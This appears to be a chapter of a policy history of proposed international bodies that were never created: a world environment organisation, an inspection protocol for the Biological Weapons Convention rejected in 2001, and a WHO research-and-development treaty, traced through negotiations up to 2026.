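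UNESCO was also short of money, having lost about a third of its budget when the United States left in 1984, followed by Britain and Singapore. It refused to take on IBI's staff or debts and continued only the IBI tasks that its own programme did not already cover.

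## Environment: fifty years of proposals for a world environment organization

Supporters of a world environment organisation have never secured a treaty, whereas the computing centre had one but too few members and too little money. The UN has specialised agencies for health, labour, shipping and tourism, but it deals with the environment mainly through UNEP, a programme with no power over states. Groups of governments have asked for something stronger four times since 1989, and each time they got a modest reform or nothing.

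The idea of a world environment organization is older than UNEP. *World Environment Organization* (2020), a short reference article, traces it to George Kennan, the American diplomat best known for the policy of containing the Soviet Union.

### Kennan's agency

Kennan was a private scholar when he published his plan in *Foreign Affairs* in April 1970, so no government backed it. The reprint, *To Prevent a World Wasteland* (Kennan, 1971), gives an International Environmental Agency four jobs. It would collect information, coordinate the many existing programmes, and set standards that it would press governments to adopt. The fourth job, which Kennan thought the most important, was to make and enforce rules for places that no state owns, such as the high seas and outer space. That might eventually require patrol ships and licences for using the seabed.

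Kennan did not want the UN to run it. He thought that giving every state a say would cause delay and bring in many countries that could contribute little. He preferred a club of about ten leading industrial states, including communist ones, plus the Scandinavian countries and perhaps the Benelux countries. Each government would hand the staffing and supervision to a scientific institution such as its national academy. Scientists would first work out what the environment needed, and governments would then negotiate how much of it to accept.

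Kennan's proposed agency would begin by giving advice and gain enforcement powers later, as governments agreed to treaties. He thought it might eventually cost 1 percent of its sponsors' military budgets. The United States was spending about $80 billion a year on defence, so its share would have been about $800 million.

The plan was weak because developing countries had little reason to accept rules from a club that excluded them, and they already had a majority in the General Assembly.

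### The small programme of 1972

The General Assembly had by then agreed to hold a conference on the environment in Stockholm in June 1972. That December it created UNEP by resolution. Resources' *Stockholm the morning after*, written at the time, describes UNEP as a small staff under a council of 58 governments. It would have a fund of voluntary contributions, expected to reach $20 million a year for the first five years. That was a fortieth of what the United States alone would have contributed under Kennan's formula.

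British government papers give some reason to suspect that rich countries deliberately made UNEP weak. The Jamaica Observer's *Secret club cripples UN environment talks* (2002) reports that Belgium, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and the United States met privately before the Stockholm conference to limit its agenda, and that they kept trade and economic activity out of the talks. Britain also wanted to protect its supersonic airliner, Concorde, from rules on sonic booms and high-altitude pollution. Afterward, the United States Delegation (1972) told the secretary of state that the conference had been a considerable success for American interests. The delegation had supported 107 of the 109 proposals for action and opposed the other two, which concerned compensation for developing countries and a fund for housing.

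These papers are about the agenda and show little about why UNEP became a programme. Maria Ivanova studied that choice through archives and interviews in *Designing the United Nations Environment Programme* (2007) and concluded that the founders did not set out to make a weak body. Maurice Strong, the Canadian who ran the Stockholm conference, and the officials around him wanted a small, flexible one. They reasoned that a specialised agency would have only the same rank as the Food and Agriculture Organization or the World Health Organization, and so would be badly placed to coordinate them. A unit inside the UN could look across the system and prompt others to act. A big agency would also have had to take environmental work away from existing agencies, which would have resisted.

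UNEP's design included a coordinating board through which the existing agencies protected their interests and gained access to the new secretariat.

Ivanova's explanation of UNEP's legal form is the more convincing, because it fits what the designers wrote and the agencies' evident concern. But the design relied on persuasion, and two other decisions made persuasion harder. UNEP depended on voluntary contributions, and the General Assembly placed it in Nairobi, far from the agencies it was supposed to coordinate, which had their offices in Geneva, Rome and Paris. Developing countries had campaigned for a UN headquarters in one of their capitals, and Nairobi was the first to get one.

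### Proposals from 1989 to 2009

The Netherlands, France and Norway led the next attempt, in 1989. Georgeson's *Why is there no World Environment Organisation?* links it to the Montreal Protocol, which came into force that year and needed someone to manage the cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals. The declaration that 24 governments signed at The Hague in March was broader and called for an authority to protect the atmosphere, either new or built from existing institutions, that could sometimes take decisions without unanimous agreement. Large countries had the most to lose, since a majority could outvote them on how they produced energy. The United States, the Soviet Union, China and Britain did not sign. In 1992, governments instead opened separate treaties on climate change and biodiversity for signature.

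At UNEP's council meeting in February 1997, some Asian countries, including India, blocked a task force that would have planned reforms. Britain and the United States, which together provided almost a third of UNEP's funding, responded by refusing to pay for 1997, according to New Scientist's *Environment body goes to pieces* (1997). The payments were voluntary, so withholding them broke no obligation.

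Germany, Brazil, Singapore and South Africa proposed a global umbrella body for the environment at the General Assembly later that year. The World Trade Organization had opened in 1995, and despite the sponsorship of two large developing countries, many other developing countries feared that a powerful environmental body would give rich ones an excuse to restrict their exports. The United States did not want a new organisation either. The most visible reform of those years was a regular forum of environment ministers, which a 1998 Assembly resolution had envisaged. Ministers agreed at Malmö in 2000 that a summit two years later should consider a stronger structure, according to the *Summary report, 1–12 December 2025* (2025) of the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which covers UN environmental talks.

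France then took over as chief sponsor. President Jacques Chirac called in 2003 for a UN Environment Organization, and the European Union adopted the plan. The plan would have turned UNEP into a specialised agency but kept its headquarters in Nairobi, which answered Kenya's main worry. At a conference in Paris in February 2007, 46 countries backed the idea, but the United States, China, Russia and India did not. American officials preferred better coordination to a new bureaucracy, while many developing countries wanted money for development and suspected that an environmental agency would bring them obligations without funds.

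Meanwhile, the UN was discussing a less ambitious reform that grew out of its 2005 summit. Diplomats had a draft in 2008, but Georgeson records that the effort had stalled by February 2009. The draft was designed to offend nobody, so its failure suggests that fear of a powerful new agency was only part of the problem.

### Rio+20: every country gets a seat

The most promising moment came in June 2012 at the UN Conference on Sustainable Development (Rio+20) in Rio de Janeiro. The members of the European Union and the African Union, together with some other developing countries, supported making UNEP a specialised agency. The coalition was much larger than in 1989 or 1997, and it crossed the usual division between rich and poor countries. The United States, Russia and China did not back the proposal.

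Governments compromised by asking the General Assembly to open UNEP's council to every UN member and to give UNEP "secure, stable, adequate" money, including more from the UN's regular budget. Within a year, the General Assembly opened the council to all members and renamed it the UN Environment Assembly, which first met in June 2014. Achim Steiner, UNEP's director at the time, called it the world's parliament on the environment.

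The proposal for a world environment organisation clearly stalled at Rio+20, where governments gave UNEP's governing body universal membership but refused UNEP agency status. Comparing that body to a parliament overstates its standing, since UNEP remained a programme. Universal membership answered the old complaint that 58 governments were deciding for everyone. It also removed one of the easier arguments for a new agency, which would now have much the same members.

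### A separate treaty for each problem

Governments kept making environmental treaties while they argued about an organisation. Felix Dodds and Chris Spence, who have long followed UN environmental talks, write for Inter Press Service that hundreds of multilateral environmental agreements are in force, perhaps 20 to 30 of them core global ones. Each of the main ones has its own secretariat, budget and meeting of member states, usually called a conference of the parties. The climate treaty's secretariat is in Bonn, the biodiversity treaty's is in Montreal, and the one for trade in endangered species is in Geneva.

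Negotiating a separate treaty for each problem was sensible because the countries willing to deal with one problem could settle it without waiting for agreement on everything else. The ozone treaties are the usual example of success, and UNEP, which hosted the talks, contributed a good deal to them.

The same treaties make a world organisation harder to create. Each is a legal agreement between its own parties, so no outside body can take it over without their consent. Supporters of a merger would have to win that consent separately for each of the 20 or 30 core treaties. They would face some of the same opponents every time, including secretariat staff worried about their jobs and governments that like hosting the secretariats.

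Environmental treaties also have different members. If a world organisation absorbed the biodiversity convention, which the United States has not joined, and gave all its members a vote, the United States could vote on rules that don't bind it. To avoid this, the organisation would have to let only the parties to each treaty vote on it, which would preserve much of the present division within the new organisation. The World Trade Organization deals with a similar problem by requiring members to accept nearly all its agreements together. Governments accepted this only because they badly wanted access to each other's markets, and no environmental treaty offers an equivalent reward.

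Partial mergers are possible. The Basel, Rotterdam and Stockholm conventions, which cover hazardous waste and chemicals, have been combining their administration since 2009, though they remain three treaties, each with its own set of parties.

### Where UNEP's money comes from

UNEP has three main sources of income. A small amount comes from assessed contributions to the UN's regular budget. Governments also give voluntary money to the Environment Fund, which UNEP can spend across its approved programme. Donors earmark the rest for particular projects or subjects. In recent years the split has been very roughly 5%, 15% and 80%. The table applies those shares to an invented year in which UNEP receives $500 million.

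| Source | Share | Amount | Who mainly decides its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessed (UN regular budget) | 5% | $25 million | UN General Assembly |
| Voluntary, flexible (Environment Fund) | 15% | $75 million | UNEP and its Assembly |
| Voluntary, earmarked | 80% | $400 million | The donor |

In this example, UNEP's members collectively control only $100 million. If they passed a resolution on sandstorms that no donor wanted to fund, UNEP would have to find the money in that $100 million, which also pays for much of its permanent staff. In December 2025 Russia complained that governments had done too little to carry out a resolution on sand and dust storms, and proposed a general fund to pay for every decision, including those that rich countries don't favour. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, the proposal went no further.

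An agency would normally collect its own assessed dues, which is one reason supporters want agency status and large payers don't. On the UN scale, the United States owes 22%, or $5.5 million of the $25 million in the table. If dues on the same scale had to cover the whole $500 million, the American bill would be $110 million and the Chinese bill about $100 million. Agencies also take voluntary money, so the real bills would be smaller, but a country that now chooses what to give would have to pay for work that other members could choose.

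The Environment Assembly approved a budget of $200 million for the Environment Fund for 2026 and 2027 together, and UNEP's director, Inger Andersen, had to urge governments to pay it. The budget for 2012 and 2013, before every country had a seat on UNEP's governing body, was about $190 million. The fund's founders expected $20 million a year, which is nearly $150 million in today's money. The current budget is $100 million a year, although UNEP now has far more to do.

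### Would an organisation have helped?

The political scientist Frank Biermann made the best-known argument in favour in *The Case for a World Environment Organization* (2000). Biermann saw three failings. Nobody coordinated the growing number of treaties, international environmental law developed slowly and unevenly, and poor countries received too little money and technology to comply with it. He proposed upgrading UNEP to a specialised agency, broadly on the model of the World Health Organization, rather than giving a new body power to punish states. The agency's assembly could draft treaties and set common reporting rules, and its secretariat could gradually take over work that many small ones were doing separately. To reassure developing countries, he suggested that decisions require a majority of both the North and the South, as under the Montreal Protocol.

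Adil Najam replied in *The Case Against a New International Environmental Organization* (2003) that supporters of a new organisation had mistaken a political failure for an organisational one. Rich countries had not kept the promises of money and technology they made at the 1992 Earth Summit, and reorganising institutions would not make them do so. In Najam's view, UNEP had achieved a lot with very little. Governments that wanted a stronger body could start by funding UNEP properly, and if they would not, there was little reason to expect them to fund its successor.

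Sebastian Oberthür and Thomas Gehring made a more theoretical objection in a 2004 article on reforming international environmental governance. International rules come from bargains between states, so a new organisation changes the rules only if it changes how states bargain. Raising UNEP's legal status alone does not do this. States would have to accept majority decisions, which they have shown little wish to do, or negotiate several subjects as a package. Packages can help when a country gives way on one subject to gain on another, but they can also spread a deadlock. For example, an oil exporter unhappy about climate rules could hold up an agreement on chemicals. Oberthür and Gehring therefore preferred to improve and link existing treaties.

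The 2012 change to UNEP partly tests these views. Its governing body gained 135 members and a grander name, but the planned budget of its central fund hardly changed. This supports Najam but doesn't refute Biermann, who wanted compulsory dues, which UNEP never got. Even compulsory dues offer limited protection, since the IAEA has them and nearly ran out of cash in 2026.

The critics have the stronger argument on the main question, why states act on some environmental problems and not others. The strongest environmental regime, on ozone, developed without a world organisation, while the climate treaty has struggled to reduce emissions despite its large secretariat. Biermann's case for a single organisation is stronger on the everyday burden of dealing with many separate bodies. A small country must send officials to many meetings in different cities and report separately to each secretariat.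 A single organisation could greatly reduce that burden, even if it never changed a large country's policies.

In *The Promise of New Institutionalism* (2013), Marjanneke Vijge asked why no such organisation existed after forty years of debate. Vijge's answer was that governments disagreed about what they wanted, existing bodies had their own interests to defend, and every earlier choice made it easier to adjust the present system than to replace it. This last effect, which social scientists call path dependence, helps to explain why the proposals did worse over time even as their support grew. In 1972 a new agency would have disturbed a handful of UN organisations. By 2012 it would also have had to accommodate dozens of treaties, each with its own secretariat or host.

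This account probably understates the role of the great powers. The United States has been reluctant each time since 1989, and Russia and China did not support agency status in 2012. With US support, the treaties would still have been hard to merge, but a specialised agency with a proper budget would have been quite possible.

### Nairobi and the UN review, 2025–2026

At the seventh UN Environment Assembly in December 2025, Mexico proposed a much smaller change. Its draft resolution invited governments to consider placing the secretariats of future environmental treaties in Nairobi and holding their meetings there, according to Down To Earth's *UN Environmental Assembly drops resolution on strengthening UNEP Nairobi headquarters* (2025). Many developing countries supported it. Ken Mwathe of the conservation group BirdLife International argued that bringing the scattered offices together would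 save money and reduce travel.

Even this faced most of the old objections. When negotiators discussed moving existing secretariats, some warned about the cost and the loss of experienced staff. Others wanted UNEP to become more efficient before it took on a larger role. A newer dispute concerned Kenya's laws against homosexuality. Some delegations wanted guarantees that diplomatic privileges would cover the spouses and dependants of all UN staff, including gay staff.

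Mexico withdrew the draft and submitted a new version two days before the close. Switzerland, Russia, Saudi Arabia, the UK, Qatar and the EU objected, partly because there was no time to negotiate it. Switzerland hosts several of the secretariats. The EU had campaigned for a full agency in 2012, and its objection to a late, modest text about location shows how little remains of that coalition. Mexico withdrew the second version but reserved the right to bring it back, and Kenya asked governments to keep the subject open. Saudi Arabia stressed that each treaty is independent. The United States dissociated itself from everything the Assembly adopted, criticising "bloated multilateralism" and any attempt to create new mandates for UNEP.

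A shortage of money has since revived the subject. UN Secretary-General António Guterres launched a review called UN80 in March 2025, and Inter Press Service's *Nature and the Environment* (2026) puts the target for cuts at roughly 20%. Some staff are already moving from New York and Geneva to cheaper cities, including Nairobi, where UNEP is based. UNEP's headquarters may therefore grow because the UN needs to save money, after decades in which arguments about good government achieved little.

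The heads of UNEP and the climate treaty's secretariat led the review's work on the environment. *UN 80 INITIATIVE. WORK PACKAGE # 27. ENVIRONMENT* (Dodds, 2026) reproduces their briefing to the General Assembly on 29 June. They found that there are overlaps and gaps between treaties, and that scientific bodies make little use of each other's results. Their ten recommendations include a stronger coordinating group, shared administration and a request that governments "explore consolidation options where feasible". IISD's *UN80 update addresses efforts to reform environmental governance* (2026) reports that governments at an earlier briefing in Bonn broadly welcomed the work. The two heads did not recommend a specialised agency, which is unsurprising because they run two of the bodies that it would absorb or replace.

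Stakeholder Forum (2025), a non-governmental group that works on public participation in the UN, proposed a more ambitious plan. It would group the treaties into three clusters and bring back the ministers' forum to deal with the links between them. One cluster would contain the climate and ozone conventions. The plan is much more modest than Biermann's, but it would still need the consent of each treaty's parties.

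The United Nations' *UN80 Initiative Progress and Next Steps* (2026) scheduled an information brief from Guterres for September 2026 and left it to him whether to make proposals to governments. The Environment Assembly next meets in Nairobi in December 2027.

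## Biological weapons: the inspection body rejected in 2001

The main treaty on biological weapons, the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ and toxin weapons but provides for no inspectors to check that members comply. A member that suspects another of a violation can call for consultations, as Cuba did in 1997 over a complaint against the United States, or go to the Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. Since 1987 members have also exchanged information about their laboratories, though they have no legal duty to do so.

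The Soviet Union helped to draft the convention, then ran a vast secret weapons programme in breach of it. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Moscow blamed tainted meat until President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the site had done weapons work.

Other members wanted to negotiate an inspection system in 1991, but the United States blocked them. Kenneth Ward, later deputy head of the American delegation, explains the American position in *The BWC Protocol* (Ward, 2004). The George H. W. Bush administration thought no international system could verify compliance with the convention, and agreed only to a study by experts. President Clinton's officials shared this doubt but thought more openness would still deter some cheating. In 1994 the members set up an Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a protocol (a supplementary treaty), and talks began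 in Geneva the next year.

### What the protocol would have done

By 2001 the negotiators' draft was 343 pages long, with many disputed passages in square brackets. In March the chairman, the Hungarian ambassador Tibor Tóth, proposed a 218-page compromise to replace it. The compromise would have created an international organisation, which diplomats nicknamed the OPBW, to run the checks.

Each government would declare every year the sites most useful for making weapons, such as vaccine plants, biodefence laboratories and places that worked with listed germs. The organisation's staff would visit some of these sites, chosen at random, and could make a further visit if consultations did not settle questions about a declaration. A member that suspected a breach could request an investigation of a site or of an unusual outbreak of disease, but the investigation would go ahead only if the organisation's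 executive council voted for it.

The visits would have been much less intrusive than an IAEA inspection. The host country would control what visitors saw, and visitors could not take samples. Barbara Hatch Rosenberg, who chaired a working group on biological weapons at the Federation of American Scientists, defended this design in *Allergic Reaction*, published shortly before the talks collapsed. She wrote that the protocol was meant to raise or settle suspicions rather than find a smoking gun, and that governments could then point their intelligence services at the doubtful places.

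Even such light checks could deter a government from making weapons. Suppose, for illustration, that a country has 5,000 sites that could make a weapon, declares 100 of them, and receives five random visits a year. A declared site then has a 5% chance of a visit in any one year and about a 40% chance over ten years. An undeclared site has no chance unless another member asks for an investigation. But a government making weapons would ideally hide the work inside a commercial plant, which gives it an excuse to buy the equipment. Douglas MacEachin, a former CIA deputy director whom Rosenberg cites, thought it would not risk this if it had to declare the plant. It would have to use a secret site, which is much harder to explain if somebody finds it.

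### The American refusal

On 25 July 2001 Donald Mahley, the chief American negotiator, told the Ad Hoc Group that his government could not support the text "even with changes". His speech appears in full in the US State Department's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001).

Mahley mainly argued that the protocol would send inspectors to the wrong places. The United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, perhaps tens of thousands, and the list changed constantly. Governments would declare a more or less arbitrary few, inspectors would visit a random few of those, and most visits would take place in the countries least likely to be making weapons. His government had also considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and concluded that even these would not give reliable answers.

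He then argued that the visits would do harm. A production line's capacity can reveal how large a market a company expects, and its layout may be what makes it efficient. A company that used its right to hide such things might look guilty, and a competitor or hostile government could exploit the suspicion. If the United States declared all of its biodefence work, it would also expose sensitive information, but exemptions would let other countries hide weapons work.

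Mahley also objected to the new organisation itself. Some developing countries wanted it to promote trade in biotechnology, which he thought was a job for other bodies, and he feared that "overlapping mandates" would make existing organisations less effective. No existing organisation seems to have made that complaint, and the World Health Organization and several other health institutions had formed an alliance that offered to help carry out the protocol's work on infectious disease.

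Rosenberg had already answered most of these objections. American officials were judging the protocol by whether it would detect any violation with high confidence before it became a military threat, which its drafters had never intended it to do. Mahley had said as much to Congress in September 2000, when he also called the likely impact on American facilities "manageable". Several of the weaknesses he complained of, including the loopholes for biodefence sites and the ban on sampling, came from American demands. Other countries had reported 12 trial visits, and all had concluded that the hosts could protect confidential information.

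Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001) rebutted the speech point by point in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*. They also counted more than 450 working papers, of which the United States had submitted about 16, Britain 44 and South Africa 78. The count is a crude measure of effort, but it fits Ward's account of a US government too divided to lead. From 1995 to 2000, American officials who wanted to copy the chemical weapons treaty fought with others who thought it was a false analogy.

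Mahley was probably right that a careful government could have hidden a weapons programme from the protocol's inspectors. Ward points out that a single room of small equipment can produce enough germs for a devastating attack. But the protocol would have been useful in a case like Sverdlovsk, where an investigation would have forced Moscow to open the site or refuse in public. Even the American officials most sceptical of the chemical model had wanted strong investigations, which their government gave up when it rejected the text "even with changes".

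Biodefence secrecy may have played a larger part in the American refusal than Mahley's speech suggested. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that American agencies had secretly built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb, and had assembled a small germ factory from ordinary commercial parts, to learn more about the threat. A Pentagon spokeswoman, Victoria Clarke, denied that the refusal had anything to do with keeping such projects secret. But she said the protocol "would make it very hard to do biodefense", according to the Arms Control Association's *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted*.

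### The drug industry

American drug companies objected to only part of the protocol. Their trade association, PhRMA, wrote a joint article with members of the Federation of American Scientists in August 2000, *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States* (Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues). Both groups supported yearly declarations and investigations of suspected breaches. They disagreed about visits to sites that nobody suspected, which the companies thought would endanger their reputations and trade secrets. A single strain of bacteria can represent a large part of a company's investment. Both groups agreed that American law should let a plant's own managers, rather than the government, decide what visitors could see.

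The industry also thought that visits would be useless. Companies would know the date well in advance, and officials told Seachrist, a reporter for the trade publication BioWorld, that a plant could remove evidence of weapons work by flushing its pipes with bleach. Visits could still reveal a company's secrets, because nobody can rearrange a factory for every visit.

Rosenberg noted that European companies, often branches of the same multinationals, were working with governments that supported the protocol. She accused American officials of encouraging the industry's complaints to hide policy concerns they did not want to state. The American trade groups took no public position on Tóth's text, so they probably made the refusal easier but were not its main cause.

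### Other governments' objections

*BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*, by Whitehair and Brugger, reports that only the United States withheld its support for the protocol at the July session. More than 50 of the roughly 55 states in the talks had just endorsed Tóth's text as the basis for finishing the work. Agreement was further off than this suggests. In May, a group that included China, Iran and Pakistan had asked the negotiators to return to the long draft, and other governments also had serious demands.

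Russia's proposals were the most damaging. Under the convention, whether a stock of germs is legal depends on its purpose, but Russia wanted the protocol to set quantities below which inspectors would presume that a stock was peaceful. Because germs multiply, a small stock can be enough to start a weapons programme, so this rule would have protected almost any programme. Russia also wanted to drop investigations of suspicious outbreaks, which would have covered a case like Sverdlovsk, and China agreed. Pakistan wanted a right to refuse any investigation on grounds of national security.

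Many developing countries cared more about trade and aid. Members of the convention had promised the fullest possible exchange of biological equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes, and these countries thought rich ones had broken that promise. Iran, India, Pakistan and China wanted binding rules on exports and an end to the Australia Group, an informal club of mostly Western states that coordinates controls on equipment useful for chemical and biological weapons. In 1999 developing countries also proposed that the organisation make fewer random visits whenever it received more requests for technical help than planned, which might have meant no random visits in a busy year.

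After Mahley's speech, none of these governments had to defend its position. Rissanen (2001), in *Deep Disappointment But Restrained Reactions to US Decision*, reported a suspicion that a few states had endorsed the text only to score "cheap points", because they expected an American refusal. Iran had found the text hard to accept, but its criticism of Washington was among the harshest. China and India joined a mild statement by the non-aligned countries and made no comment of their own.

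Ward thinks that the talks would have failed anyway and that the United States was a "convenient scapegoat". He had served in the American delegation until February 2001, so he had some interest in this conclusion, though he documents the other governments' demands in detail. But Elisa Harris, who had coordinated policy on biological weapons in the Clinton White House, wrote that Clinton's administration would have embraced the protocol. Compromise texts from chairmen had also rescued the talks on chemical weapons and a nuclear test ban, after Western governments made further concessions. With American support, the most likely result was probably a later and weaker protocol, and Russia's position on outbreaks would have been the hardest obstacle. Even so, the talks ended when they did because the United States rejected the protocol.

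Rissanen found that the other governments were unwilling to continue without the United States, although governments had banned landmines without it in 1997. A landmine ban is useful even if some armies stay out, but the inspection body would have lacked the country with the largest biotechnology industry and the most extensive declared biodefence programme, and would probably have lost about a fifth of its budget.

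The delegates could not agree on a report of their work because they disagreed over whether to blame the United States. On 1 November, after letters containing anthrax had killed four people in the United States, President George W. Bush proposed other measures, none of which would have required a new organisation. *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2002) lists these measures, which included national criminal laws, a code of ethics for scientists and a UN procedure for investigating outbreaks. At a conference that December, the United States was the only country to call for a formal end to the Ad Hoc Group, according to the Arms Control Association. The conference adjourned for a year and then agreed only to hold annual meetings.

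### Why chemical weapons were different

Governments had agreed to inspections for chemical weapons only a few years earlier. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force in 1997, when the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) began work in The Hague. Members declare their stocks and production plants, and inspectors count the weapons, seal them and watch their destruction. In July 2023 the OPCW confirmed that members had destroyed all the chemical weapons they had declared, about 72,000 tonnes.

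Inspectors can count chemical weapons because an army needs tonnes of them, but bacteria can be grown quickly from a tiny sample. According to American slides hosted by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2021), an *E. coli* bacterium weighs about a trillionth of a gram and can copy itself every 15 minutes. After 40 doublings in ten hours, one bacterium would have become about a trillion, weighing roughly a gram in total. Five hours later they would weigh about a tonne, if food and space lasted. A country can therefore keep a small starter culture instead of a stockpile and take over an ordinary factory for a few days. The IAEA's accounting would not work here, because inspectors could not calculate how much there should be from opening stock plus receipts.

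Chemical and biological weapons also differ in the factories that can make them. The main ingredients of chemical weapons are poisonous and corrosive, so only a limited number of plants make them, and those plants look distinctive. Mahley argued that an undeclared plant of this kind would be suspicious in itself, whereas almost any sizeable biological facility could make a weapon.

The American chemical industry also helped to design the inspections. Klotz and colleagues credit it with helping to write the rules on inspectors' access, and CSIS, a Washington research institute, described it as a valuable partner. The companies had a commercial reason to want the chemical weapons treaty, because it restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that have not joined. The biological protocol seems to have offered drug companies no comparable benefit.

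Washington and Moscow were also closer on chemical weapons than on biological ones. They held the world's largest chemical stocks, and in 1990 they agreed to stop production and destroy most of what they had. They could not make a similar bargain over biological weapons, because the United States had renounced them in 1969 and had no stocks left to trade. It also suspected Russia of keeping a secret programme. In 1992 the United States, Britain and Russia agreed to visit one another's biological sites, but the arrangement collapsed within a few years.

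These differences explain why inspecting biology is harder, but they don't support all of Mahley's case. Rosenberg points out that the chemical treaty already covers toxins and many drug factories, and that its inspections are more intrusive than the visits Mahley rejected. His objection about company secrets was therefore weaker than his objection about cheats. The OPCW has trouble with cheats too. After Syria joined in 2013 and declared a stockpile, OPCW investigators later found that its forces had gone on using chemical weapons.

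### A support unit and a working group

In 2006 the convention's members agreed to create a three-person Implementation Support Unit within the UN's disarmament office in Geneva, and in 2022 they added a fourth post. The unit organises meetings and collects the information members exchange each year, but it has no power to inspect. By comparison, the OPCW, which oversees the ban on chemical weapons, employs about 500 people.

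The 2022 conference also set up a working group on strengthening the convention. Its seven subjects include verification, which members had not formally negotiated since 2001. The group decides by consensus, as the Ad Hoc Group did.

President Donald Trump then raised hopes that the United States would change its mind when he told the General Assembly on 23 September 2025 that the country would pioneer an AI-based verification system for the convention. A day later Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States "totally rejects" attempts by international bodies to govern AI, according to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*. The two positions are compatible, because Kratsios was rejecting international oversight of AI, which Trump had not proposed.

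Little has followed in public. Richard Guthrie, who has reported on the convention's meetings since 2006, mentions no American proposal for an AI system in his daily accounts of the working group's August 2026 session (CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group*, 2026). He also records American questions about the words "legally-binding" in the passages on verification. The White House reportedly told officials in August to examine how to counter biological threats that AI makes possible, which is a different task from checking whether states obey the convention (German Marshall Fund's *Operational Biosecurity Diplomacy*, 2026).

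Even if the software worked, it could only search trade records, scientific papers and satellite images for signs of a weapons programme. Someone would still have to visit the suspicious site, and the convention gives nobody the right to do that.

By the end of August the working group's members had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the text of their draft report. The rest contains the hardest disputes, including the one over export controls that divided the Ad Hoc Group. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) described that issue as still "deeply contested". Russia and Iran have objected to parts of the draft in recent sessions. Members also disagree about a fund to help developing countries. Negotiators first planned to finance it through assessed contributions, then switched to voluntary ones to win consensus. The United States has since resisted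 letting the fund accept donations from non-members of the convention, such as the European Union.

The draft would create one mechanism for scientific advice and another for international cooperation. It would also enlarge the support unit, though in February the delegates left the staff numbers blank (CBW Events, 2026). On verification, it would set up another group to continue the discussion, so the convention would still have no inspectors even if delegates agreed on the whole draft. In August they were still arguing over whether any arrangements the group considered could be legally binding.

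The working group's final session opens in Geneva on 7 December 2026, with five days to finish. Its report then goes to a conference of all members in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that if the group fails, "the whole process risks imploding". Some delegates have begun to ask whether another treaty, such as the 1925 Geneva Protocol, would serve them better. The protocol bans the use of biological weapons but also has no inspectors.

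## Health: the proposed threats council and the research treaty

Anyone who proposes a new international health body has to explain why the World Health Organization (WHO), founded in 1948, cannot do the job. The WHO's members meet each May as the World Health Assembly, and Article 19 of its constitution lets them adopt binding conventions by a two-thirds vote. By 2012 they had used that power once, to adopt a convention on tobacco control in 2003.

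### A minimum for research spending

Drug companies recover the cost of research by charging high prices while their patents last. This gives them little reason to work on diseases such as sleeping sickness, whose victims are mostly too poor to pay. A WHO commission reported on the problem in 2006, WHO members adopted a global strategy in 2008, and an expert group reported in 2010. Knowledge Ecology International, a campaign group, notes that both the commission and the negotiators of the strategy considered a research treaty.

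Members then appointed another expert group, which published WHO's *Research and Development to Meet Health Needs in Developing Countries* (2012). The group recommended a binding convention under Article 19. Every country would spend at least 0.01% of its GDP in public money on research into the health needs of developing countries. The group estimated that this would raise about $6 billion a year, up to twice what governments were spending. Each country would pay 20% to 50% of its obligation into a common fund and could spend the rest on its own research. Public money would pay for the research in advance, so manufacturers would not need to charge high prices to recover its cost.

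Germany's GDP in 2010 was about $3.3 trillion, so 0.01% came to roughly $330 million a year. The group put actual German spending at $34 million, or 0.0012% of GDP, which means Germany would have had to spend eight to ten times as much. The common fund alone would have received between about $65 million and $165 million of the total, up to almost five times Germany's existing research budget for these diseases.

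The United States already met the target, spending $1.46 billion, or 0.01% of GDP. This was almost four-fifths of the total for the 18 rich countries in the group's table. But about 94% of that money went through departments other than its aid agency. Contributing to the common fund at the suggested rate would have moved $290 million to $730 million a year from research that American officials controlled to research chosen internationally. This gave the United States a reason to object to the loss of control, while Germany and Japan had reason to object to the cost.

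In *A New Deal for Global Health R&D?* (2012), the group's chairs, Røttingen and Chamas, presented the coming Assembly as an opportunity for substantial progress. Intellectual Property Watch's *The WHO's Final Sprint Toward An International Convention On R&D* (2012) described a convention as closer than ever.

### From a treaty to demonstration projects

Some delegations came to the May 2012 Assembly with draft resolutions supporting a binding agreement. According to CMAJ's *Binding R&D convention put on hold* (2012), the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières accused the United States, Japan and the European Union, led by France, of making every effort to block progress. The Assembly passed a compromise proposed by Brazil that called for more research spending and sent the group's report to the WHO's regional committees, then to a meeting open to all members. The charity still hoped for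 a treaty, because the tobacco convention had begun in a similar way (BMJ's *Plan to stimulate research in developing countries is put on hold*).

The meeting took place that November, and in 2013 the Assembly adopted a plan without a convention. The WHO would set up an observatory to track health research, and governments would pay for a few "demonstration projects" to test the group's ideas, such as sharing results openly. Members put off the question of a convention until 2016 and did not open negotiations then either. By then governments had given or promised about $11 million of the roughly $85 million that the projects and observatory needed. The common fund in the experts' plan would have received at least $1.2 billion a year.

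The observatory opened in 2017. The proposal's supporters had seen it as a starting point, but the 2013 article *The mismatch between the health research and development (R&D) that is needed* warned that the Global Forum for Health Research, an earlier organisation with a similar mandate, had recently closed. The Forum had tracked spending but never managed a full survey of what research the world needed.

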